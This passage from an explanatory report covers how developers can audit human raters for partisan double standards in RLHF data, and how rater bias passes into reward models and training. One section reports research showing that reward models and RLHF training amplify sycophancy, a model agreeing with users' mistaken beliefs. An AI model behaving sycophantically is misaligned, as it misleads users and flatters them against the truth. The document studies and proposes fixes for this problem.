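| Asymmetry shrinks when accuracy pays | Unlikely to explain the part that disappears | Unlikely to explain the part that disappears | Possible if raters read more closely | Careless reading; misses motives that raters mistake for honest judgment |
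| Asymmetry remains when an extra sentence fixes the meaning | Not excluded | Not excluded | Excluded for the details supplied | Assumptions about other details; can't identify a motive alone |

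## Biased raters whom swap items miss

The added tests help an auditor interpret an asymmetry in a rater's scores, but some biased raters don't show one. Suppose a Democratic rater gives the share-trading paragraph a 5 under both labels. She may be impartial, or she may have skipped the label or repeated her first score from memory. She may also have a bias that this item can't detect.

### Careless raters and crowded scales

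A rater who gives every text a 4 has an asymmetry of zero and, because her scores never vary, a standard error of zero. By these measures, she appears to be the fairest and most reliable person on the panel. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of how people correct AI-suggested annotations, checked for this pattern by repeating its analysis without the annotators who had chosen the same label for all ten items. The main findings did not change.

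Attention checks are a poor test for partisanship, but they help to show whether a rater's equal scores on swapped items mean anything. *InterSocialBench* (2026), a questionnaire about how companion robots should behave, gives each respondent matched pairs of scenarios, with the two halves spaced apart, along with three attention checks and one repeated item. An auditor can also check whether a rater's scores on ordinary items rise and fall with the rest of the panel's.

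Partial inattention is harder to spot. If a rater notices the senator's party only half the time, her measured asymmetry will average 0.6 when her true asymmetry is 1.2. The lower figure is a fair estimate of her effect on the dataset if she also misses half the party cues in her ordinary work, but it is too low if ordinary responses mention the party in every paragraph, which makes her more likely to notice it.

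Swap items can understate an attentive rater's bias when her scores are near the top of the scale. Suppose a generous rater, using a seven-point scale, gives four paragraphs 5, 6, 7 and 7 under the uncongenial label. She would add two points to each under the congenial label, but the scale stops at 7, so all four get 7. The differences are 2, 1, 0 and 0, so her measured asymmetry averages 0.75 instead of 2.

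Generous scoring may be common. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of research on human feedback, cites older experiments in which people training a computer program gave it far more positive than negative feedback. The minimum-wage item has the opposite problem. Its study is weak, so a strict rater may give it a score of 1 in both versions, which leaves her no room to mark down the result she dislikes. Some items of middling quality would give both generous and strict raters room to score the two versions differently.

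A rater can also look consistent because their scores are bunched near one end of the scale. In the PluriHarms data, Ghafouri and colleagues found a correlation of −.65 between raters' inconsistency and their average harm rating, and they associate inconsistency with more permissive judgments. The scale's upper limit could explain part of this, because scores that are mostly near 100 can't vary much. For the same reason, two scores of 100 on a pair of swapped items are weaker evidence of impartiality than two scores of 50.

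### Remembering the first answer

In an experiment on moral dilemmas, people's first answers showed a difference that their second answers hid. For *The motivated use of moral principles*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) asked 38 students whether it was right to throw one man in front of a trolley to save 100 musicians. In one version, the man was called Tyrone Payton and the musicians belonged to the New York Philharmonic. In the other, he was called Chip Ellsworth III and they belonged to the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The names were meant to suggest that the first man was Black and the second was White.

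Every student judged both versions on separate pages, and the order varied. The table shows liberal students' average support for the sacrifice, in standard deviations from the whole sample's average.

| Order | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tyrone, then Chip | −0.45 | −0.51 |
| Chip, then Tyrone | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The two groups' first answers differed by 0.64 standard deviations, with more support for sacrificing Chip. But neither group changed its answers much on the second version, so an audit that subtracted each student's two scores would have found almost no asymmetry. Across the whole sample, the two answers correlated at .98, and 24 of the 38 students gave exactly the same answers both times.

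Asking the students about bias would not have revealed it either. All of them wrote that race should not count in such a decision. In a related experiment, 92% of the adults who answered the question said they would have judged the case the same way if the victim had been another race.

The sample was small, and the gap in first answers was barely statistically significant. A trolley dilemma on the previous page is also much easier to remember than a paragraph from last week. Still, the experiment illustrates the worst case for a within-subject audit, in which every rater repeats her first score. The carryover term δ in Liu and Zhang's formula then equals −2τ, so the expected estimate, τ + δ/2, is zero no matter how large the true effect τ is.

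The first scores would still reveal a panel's bias, but they provide little information about any one rater. A rater with 12 pairs has six first scores under each label. With the same noise and variation in opinion as in the earlier single-item example, the standard error of her asymmetry would be about 0.87 points, larger than most asymmetries an auditor is looking for.

People who see both versions of an item often fail to guess what the pair is testing. Lambdin and Shaffer (2009), in *Are within-subjects designs transparent?*, showed 72 psychology students both versions of three classic experiments and asked what each experiment was testing. Even with lenient marking, only 7%, 32% and 3% guessed correctly for the three experiments.

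But a rater can repeat an earlier answer without knowing why the question is repeated. In one of the three experiments, people choose between two responses to a disease outbreak, described by either the number of lives saved or the number of deaths. Lambdin and Shaffer had a separate group of 89 students answer both versions. In their first answers, the description changed the share choosing the safer option by about 49 percentage points. In both answers combined, the difference was 28 points, which implies a difference of only about 8 points in the second answers. In the other two experiments, the first answers and the combined answers gave similar results, so how much the first answer affects the second evidently depends on the task.

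Jordan and colleagues found a similar pull in their experiment with party labels. Asking people twice reduced the effect of the labels by 25% to 56% in three samples, although only the largest reduction was statistically significant on its own. In that experiment and two others, they asked people whether their opinion had changed since earlier in the survey. The average reduction was 54% among people who answered correctly and 2% among the rest.

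This is what we would expect if people who remember their first answer stick to it. Jordan and colleagues warn against treating it as proof, because the treatment itself affected who answered correctly. A second question can also make effects larger. *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments* reports that within-subject designs amplified the effects of persuasive messages, possibly because people took the chance to revise their views.

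A rater who wants to look fair could also overcorrect. A Democrat who gave the Democratic senator's paragraph a 5 might recognise it when it is attributed to the Republican and give it a 6. If she does this on half her pairs and favours her own side by a point on the others, her average asymmetry is zero. The differences within her swapped pairs would vary more than those between her unswapped repeats, which might alert an auditor. None of these experiments shows people overcorrecting in this way.

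A rater who can identify the 24 audit items could score them impartially and score the other 2,000 tasks however she likes. The main protection is to make the audit items look like ordinary tasks, because the swap scores can't show how she scores the rest.

### Bias that the swap doesn't touch

Some biased raters pass because the auditor changed a feature that their bias doesn't depend on. Suppose a Democrat scores good arguments for a higher minimum wage 6 and equally good arguments against it 4, whoever makes them. She will pass every source swap, but a valence swap could reveal the two-point gap. Another rater might judge anonymous arguments evenly but add a point whenever the speaker is a senator from his party. He would pass the valence swaps and fail the source swaps.

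In their reply to critics, Ditto et al. write that bias can enter at several stages of processing information. Their meta-analysis found similar averages for source and content swaps, but these come from different experiments, so they don't show that a person with one bias also has the other. An auditor who uses only source swaps can report only whether a rater treats speakers evenly.

Averaging across topics can also hide a bias confined to one of them. If a rater favours her side by two points on immigration and is fair on five other topics, an audit with two pairs on each topic gives an average asymmetry of 0.33. With a standard error of 0.46, that is too small to distinguish from zero. Two pairs are too few to judge her on immigration separately, though the panel's combined results could show whether immigration is a problem for raters in general.

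### A partisan reading of the criteria

The hardest bias to detect comes from how a rater understands the rating question. Suppose a user asks how to get a permit to carry a handgun, and the chatbot explains the process. One rater believes anything that puts more guns on the street is harmful, and rates the response 6 out of 7 for harm. Another considers only whether the response helps someone break the law, and rates it 1. If the auditor changes the user from a Democrat to a Republican, both raters repeat their scores.

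Similarly, a rater on the other side who thinks it harmful to help people stay in the country illegally may mark down a list of free legal services for migrants, whichever party's website the chatbot took it from. Each of these raters applies one standard to everyone, but that standard favours a political side.

Ghafouri and colleagues explain why consistency checks can't find such raters. If one person always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive," both may give very stable ratings while measuring different things. *Bridging the Gap* similarly warns that vague instructions can lead annotators to evaluate a slightly different task from the one the researcher intended.

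It is debatable whether this counts as bias. If raters are told only to "rate how harmful the response is", all of these readings are defensible, and raters disagree partly over questions of value that the developer has left to them. Either way, if most raters share one reading, the reward model will learn it and the swap items will not have detected it.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend other tools, including differential item functioning analysis. This method compares how two groups score the same item after adjusting for how strict each group is in general. One version adds a term for the rater's party to the ordered logit model:

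P(score above k) = σ(uᵢ + vⱼ + φⱼPᵢ − cₖ).

Pᵢ is ½ for a Democratic rater and −½ for a Republican one. φⱼ is the gap between the two parties' supporters on item j, beyond any difference in their general strictness. To separate that gap from the difference in strictness, the auditor needs some items on which politics should make no difference, such as a phishing email or a recipe.

Suppose Democrats and Republicans both give phishing emails an average of 6 for harm and recipes an average of 1, but Democrats give the handgun response 5 and Republicans give it 2. General strictness can't explain that three-point gap. The two groups could define harm differently, or they could share a definition but disagree about whether permits lead to more shootings. Asking raters what they counted as harm would help show which explanation is right. The method needs enough raters from both parties, and it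 identifies items that divide the panel without showing which raters, if any, are wrong.

### What a pass or a flag is worth

The value of an audit that flags biased raters depends on how many raters are biased, just as the value of a medical test depends on how many people have the condition. Suppose a hypothetical audit covers 1,000 raters, of whom 300 are biased. It catches 60% of the biased raters (180) and wrongly flags 20% of the other 700 (140), because of noise or because an asymmetry in their ratings has an honest explanation. Of the 320 raters it flags, 56% are biased.

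The other 120 biased raters are among the 680 who pass the audit. A rater who passes still has about an 18% chance of being biased, compared with 30% before the audit.

If only 100 of the 1,000 raters are biased, the same audit catches 60 and wrongly flags 180. Only 25% of the flagged raters are then biased. The general formula is

share of flagged raters who are biased = hb / (hb + f(1 − b)),

where b is the proportion of raters who are biased, h is the proportion of biased raters the audit catches, and f is the proportion of unbiased raters it flags.

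Error rates like these are plausible for a short audit. Suppose each rater scores 12 pairs, giving an estimated asymmetry with a standard error of 0.46, and that the true asymmetry is 0.5 for biased raters and zero for the rest. Flagging everyone whose estimate is above 0.39 would catch about 60% of the biased raters and wrongly flag about 20% of the others. Raising the cut-off to 0.76 would reduce wrong flags to 5% of the unbiased raters but catch only 29% of the biased ones.

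| Biased raters in 1,000 | Cut-off | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged who are biased | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.39 | 180 | 140 | 56% | 120 |
| 300 | 0.76 | 87 | 35 | 71% | 213 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 60 | 180 | 25% | 40 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 29 | 45 | 39% | 71 |

Using more pairs reduces the effect of noise. With 32 pairs per rater, the audit could catch about 82% of the biased raters while wrongly flagging 20% of the rest. But extra pairs don't expose a rater who always repeats her first score. If a quarter of the biased raters do that, the audit can catch at most 75% of the biased raters, however many pairs it uses.

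In a real audit, nobody knows h or f. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that preference data often has no correct labels to check against, and there is no list of truly biased raters either. This uncertainty matters when an auditor estimates how many raters are biased from the proportion flagged, F, using

b = (F − f) / (h − f).

With 32% flagged, h = 0.6 and f = 0.2, the estimate is the correct 30%. If the auditor assumed a false-alarm rate of 15% instead, the estimate would be 38%, and at 25% it would be 20%.

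An auditor can estimate part of f by giving raters swaps between two labels that nobody has a reason to favour, such as two unfamiliar place names. Any flags would then be due to noise, so the estimate would leave out false alarms caused by honest beliefs about parties or policies. To estimate h, the auditor could hire people to rate as partisans would and count how many the audit catches. That estimate would probably be too high, because someone pretending to be partisan is likely to favour one side more obviously than a biased rater who believes she is being fair.

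## What to do with flagged raters and labels

A developer who finds a double standard among raters can change the task, the panel or the way training uses the labels. The best choice depends on how much of the raters' bias the reward model learns.

### From a rater's lean to a reward score

An auditor can represent a lean by adding a term for congeniality to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B + aᵢcᵢ).

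Here aᵢ is the strength of rater i's lean in log odds, and cᵢ is 1 if A is the congenial response, −1 if B is, and 0 if neither response favours a side.

Suppose a user asks about the effects of a higher minimum wage. Two responses are equally good, but one gives more space to higher pay and the other to lost jobs. A supporter of the increase with a lean of 0.5 picks the response about pay 62.2% of the time, and an opponent with an equal lean picks it 37.8% of the time. If 60% of the raters are supporters and 40% are opponents, the response about pay wins

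0.6 × 0.622 + 0.4 × 0.378 ≈ 52.4%

of the choices. An ordinary reward model has no congeniality term, so fitting it to these choices turns the surplus into a difference in quality of about 0.10. If all the raters were supporters, the response would win 62.2% of the choices and the gap would be 0.50. Opposed leans therefore cancel most of the effect, while a shared lean passes into the scores in full. Keeping only the majority vote of five raters would widen the 0.50 gap to about 0.95.

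A panel split evenly between opposed leans can still show a gap if one side leans more strongly. If half the panel leans 1.0 towards the response about pay and the other half leans 0.2 against it, raters choose that response 59% of the time. Even when opposed leans cancel, they make real differences in quality look slightly smaller. With an even split and leans of 0.5 each way, a true gap of 1 appears as 0.94.

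### How training can enlarge the gap

Training the language model on these scores can turn a small gap into a large change in behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this process for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The analysis starts from the usual training objective, which favours high scores but penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the response's score, and β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores.

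If two kinds of response differ only by a constant score gap g, training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring kind by e^(βg). The table applies this to the minimum-wage responses, assuming the model produced each kind half the time before training.

| Panel | Score gap | Share after training, β = 1 | β = 4 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% lean one way, 40% the other | 0.10 | 52% | 60% | 73% |
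| Everyone leans the same way | 0.50 | 62% | 88% | 99% |

Some developers skip this training step and instead generate several responses, then keep the one with the highest score. If the responses differ only in which side they favour, this method picks one favouring the higher-scoring side whenever there is one. With four responses, that happens about 94% of the time, whether the score gap is 0.10 or 0.50. Real responses also differ in quality, which would weaken the effect.

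Counting how often the congenial response wins can mislead about whether it scores higher on average. Shapira and colleagues show that, when preferences fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the direction of the average score gap between congenial and uncongenial responses depends on the average log odds across pairs. Suppose raters choose the congenial response 55% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, where it contains an outrageous error. It wins a majority in nine of the ten pairs, but its average log odds are −0.28, so its average score is lower.

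Their experiments used factual questions to which the user had added a mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others.

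These results support the claim that training amplifies whatever the reward model scores highly, but they don't show that it amplifies partisan bias. A reward model that scores agreement highly could reward agreeing with a Democrat's mistake as much as with a Republican's. The experiments also didn't trace the score gaps to particular raters.

### Changing what raters see

Hiding the source is the simplest remedy for a source effect. If the share-trading paragraph is attributed only to "a senator", raters can't favour a party unless they guess it from the text. The developer can then attach each rater's choice to both a Democratic and a Republican version of the prompt, so these examples don't train the reward model to score responses differently by party. But if a user asks whether a senator has contradicted her party's platform, raters need to know the party to judge the answer. Hiding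 the source also doesn't stop raters from marking down an argument because they dislike its conclusion.

The developer can also stop people from rating responses to their own political prompts. Shapira and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that raters may reward agreement with a user because they share the user's belief. If so, the bias should be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the responses. A project with many raters could easily have them rate responses to each other's prompts instead.

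Better instructions can help when raters differ over what the question means. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, criticises an OpenAI project's instruction to ensure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A rater can't tell from this whether to apply the company's policy, her community's standards or her own. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend replacing a broad term such as "high quality" with separate ratings for accuracy, completeness and clarity, illustrated with examples. They also recommend an "unsure" option so that raters without a view don't have to invent one.

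Asking people to be fair may achieve less. Ferrari (2026), in *Does Informing Partisans About Partisan Bias Reduce Partisan Bias?*, describes a 2006 study in which Charles Taber and Milton Lodge told participants to set aside their feelings and judge arguments objectively. The participants still rated arguments for their own side as stronger. Some of that gap could reflect honest prior beliefs, and asking people to be fair gives them no reason to abandon those beliefs.

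### Warning people about party cues

Ferrari tested a more specific warning on 798 American partisans. The warning was that their own party in Congress, like the other party, sometimes supports policies that many of its voters wouldn't support if they had thought carefully about them. Participants then gave their views on eight policies, from the minimum wage to electronic filing in government agencies. Each policy appeared either without party positions or with one party in favour and the other against.

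The table shows how far party positions changed support, in percentage points, compared with seeing no positions.

| Party in favour | Participants | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | Republicans | +30.4 | +16.6 |
| Republicans | Democrats | −20.2 | −14.2 |
| Democrats | Republicans | −26.0 | −30.0 |
| Democrats | Democrats | +5.2 | +5.7 |

The warning reduced the effect of Republican support among Republicans by 13.8 points (95% interval 2.6 to 24.9). The 6.0-point reduction among Democrats was not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.085), and the warning had no detectable effect when Democrats supported the policy. Without party positions, 85% of Democrats supported the policies, which left little room for a Democratic endorsement to raise their support. That can't explain why the warning had no detectable effect on Republicans when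 Democrats were in favour, and Ferrari does not explain the difference.

Everyone in the experiment, warned or not, was asked to think carefully. The unwarned group still showed large effects, which is another sign that asking for more thought isn't enough, as Tappin and McKay found. The warning did make people less confident that they could infer a policy's content from its supporters, so they had evidently taken it in.

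A developer shouldn't expect the same reduction among raters, because they score responses instead of saying which policies they support. A warning might also make raters overcorrect or recognise swap items. The developer could test a warning by giving it to a random half of the panel and comparing the two halves' asymmetries on new items some weeks later.

### Balancing the panel and modelling the lean

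Recruiting equal numbers from each side reduces a panel's lean without requiring anyone to identify biased individuals. If recruitment falls short, the developer can weight the ratings. In the panel of 60 supporters and 40 opponents, a weight of 0.83 for each supporter and 1.25 for each opponent would give both sides equal influence. Coyne describes jury learning, a method Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022. It models each rater separately and lets the developer decide which groups count and in what proportions.

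Someone still has to choose those proportions. Equal weight for Democrats and Republicans leaves out independents, while proportional weight would let the larger party's lean prevail. A balanced panel also doesn't resolve factual disputes well. If half the raters believe something false, the developer should check the facts instead of averaging the two beliefs.

A developer could instead keep the term aᵢcᵢ while fitting the reward model and drop it when scoring new responses. In principle, this removes each rater's lean and keeps her judgment of quality, but the two can be hard to tell apart. If every rater supports a higher minimum wage, a preference for the response about pay could come from the lean or from quality, and the formula fits equally well either way. Raters with the opposite lean help to separate the two, as do source-swap items. The developer also has to decide which response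 is congenial in thousands of ordinary pairs, and mistakes will leave some of the lean in the scores.

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't depend on individual raters. They subtract a penalty from the reward for responses that agree with a user's false belief, and derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from making the model more sycophantic. If the score gap is constant, the penalty equals the gap. A version for partisan bias would subtract 0.10 from the score the mixed panel's reward model gives the response about pay.

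The correction is still theoretical, although a similar penalty reduced sycophancy in a 2024 study. A version for political slant would require a reliable way to detect it, and people disagree about what counts as slanted. It would also take the model's behaviour before this training as the standard, so any slant the model already had would remain.

### Giving some raters less weight

Downweighting keeps a rater's labels but reduces their influence. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates each rater's reliability from the labels themselves. The method first guesses the true preference in each comparison. It then estimates how often each rater matches those guesses, revises the guesses by giving more weight to reliable raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Training gives more weight to comparisons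 on which reliable raters agree.

The method usually improved performance on general benchmarks. For one model trained on 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, the win rate on a set of difficult user requests rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. With a different model but the same method, the win rate fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%.

These benchmarks don't measure political fairness, and the method could strengthen a shared lean. It uses no outside information about the true preference, so, like a simple agreement check, it can count a shared lean as reliability. The method also classified more comparisons as ties (29%, up from 12%), and Huang and colleagues excluded ties from training. On political prompts, excluding ties might remove some of the lean, but it would also leave the reward model with fewer examples of contested questions.

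Weights based on swap items don't rely on consensus, since an auditor can measure a rater's asymmetry without knowing what the majority prefers. They can still shift the panel's political balance. Suppose supporters and opponents all have leans of 0.5, but the audit's topics provoke opponents more, so it flags half of the opponents and none of the supporters. Giving the flagged raters zero weight changes the panel from 60 supporters and 40 opponents to 60 and 20. The response about pay then wins 56% of the choices instead of 52.4%, and the score gap rises from 0.10 to 0.25. The reward model becomes more biased, even though the raters removed were biased themselves. The developer should therefore restore the balance between the sides after any downweighting or exclusion.

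### What filtering did to harm labels

The choice of raters can change whether a prompt is labeled harmful. *PluriHarms* (2026) describes a dataset of 15,000 harm ratings, in which 100 people rated 150 prompts chosen to include many on which people disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the more inconsistent raters from this dataset reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. The more inconsistent half also gave harm scores that were 13.19 points lower on average, on a 100-point scale.

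The 18.6% figure needs some caution because it may combine two different comparisons. In a simulation in the appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with draws from the whole panel, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they used only the more consistent half of the raters and for 11 when they used only the less consistent half. If the simulation covered all 150 prompts, those are 11.3% and 7.3%, which add up to almost exactly the headline figure.

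The filter measured inconsistency by grouping different prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, rather than by repeating items. It compared how much a rater's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of her ratings of the same size. A rater who correctly gave a mild privacy question 10 and a serious privacy violation 90 could therefore look inconsistent.

The scale's upper limit may explain some of the link between consistency and strictness. *Disentangling dispersion from mean reveals true heterogeneity-diversity relationships* derives a way to compare variation on bounded scales. For ratings from 0 to 100 with mean μ, the variance is roughly proportional to μ(100 − μ), which is 900 for a mean of 90 and 2,100 for a mean of 70.

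Dividing by each rater's own baseline removes only part of this effect. Suppose a strict rater averages 90 on a serious theme and 70 overall, while a lenient rater averages 70 and 50. If the raters differ in variability only because of the limits of the scale, with variance proportional to μ(100 − μ) for a mean score μ, their inconsistency ratios are about 0.43 (900/2,100) and 0.84 (2,100/2,500). The bottom of the scale would have the opposite effect on mild themes, so the overall effect depends on where the scores cluster. Dividing each variance by μ(100 − μ) and recalculating the correlation would help show how much of it is real.

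Rater traits predicted little of the inconsistency. In a model of 97 raters, the coefficient for political views was −0.015 with a standard error of 0.012, far too small to use for screening. Theme accounted for about half of the variance in inconsistency that the traits left unexplained, while stable differences between raters accounted for only about 11%. This is a reason to revise the prompts or instructions for the most inconsistently rated themes before removing raters. In *PluriHarms*, traits such as education and experience of toxic content did help explain how harmful people found particular prompts, so raters who are equally consistent can still hold different views.

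The main limitation is that this filter targeted general inconsistency rather than swap asymmetry, so it could keep a consistently partisan rater in the panel. Ghafouri and colleagues also did not test whether filtering produced a better reward model, which they call an open question. Filtering changed the verdicts, but that does not show that the filtered labels are more accurate.

### Removing error or removing a viewpoint

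The case for excluding a rater is that applying a double standard isn't a political viewpoint. A conservative and a liberal can disagree about the minimum wage and still give a weak study the same score, whichever result it reports. If the guidelines tell raters to ignore a speaker's party and a rater repeatedly fails to do so after retraining, her labels don't measure what the developer asked for. Keeping them in the training data also lets her political lean influence people who never agreed to it.

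The case against excluding flagged raters is that a swap item may flag people for what they honestly believe. In the earlier example of a study with uncertain methods, a rater who gave a claim a probability of 0.8 had an honest asymmetry of 1.5 points. That asymmetry would be zero for a rater at 0.5 and about 2.5 points for one at 0.95. An audit that excluded everyone above 2 points would therefore remove people for holding firm beliefs. If one side held its beliefs more firmly, it would lose more raters, even if the evidence supported that side.

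Developers disagree about whether to remove raters who diverge from their own judgments, and Coyne's account of raters' roles helps explain why. Raters may apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers don't have time to consider, provide evidence about facts or public opinion, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. Removing raters who diverge from the designers makes sense when their role is to stand in for them. OpenAI's InstructGPT project used 75% agreement with its researchers as a soft cut-off when selecting raters. Anthropic, by contrast, reported in 2022 that it hadn't filtered raters by agreement and had banned only a small number for very poor work. Coyne classes this approach as treating raters' judgments as evidence.

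If raters represent the public, excluding people for their beliefs undermines the reason for consulting them. A developer also shouldn't advertise a panel as representative after removing people who disagree with the company. Coyne recommends separating the dimensions of a rating task and choosing a suitable role for raters on each. A developer could then exclude a rater from scoring whether conclusions follow from evidence but keep her opinions about what is offensive.

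Short audits misclassify some raters, which is another reason not to exclude anyone on one result. The developer could first give a flagged rater clearer instructions and new items, with enough unswapped repeats to estimate her noise floor. If the asymmetry persists, the developer could move her to non-political tasks and ask a balanced group to rate her political comparisons again. Replacing those labels is usually better than deleting them, because deletion leaves the reward model to generalise from other topics.

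To find out whether exclusion helped, the developer can train one reward model with the flagged raters' labels and another without them, then have both score responses to swapped prompts. If the score gap between the parties' versions is no smaller for the second model, or if that model is worse at recognising accurate answers, the developer should restore the excluded labels and try another remedy.
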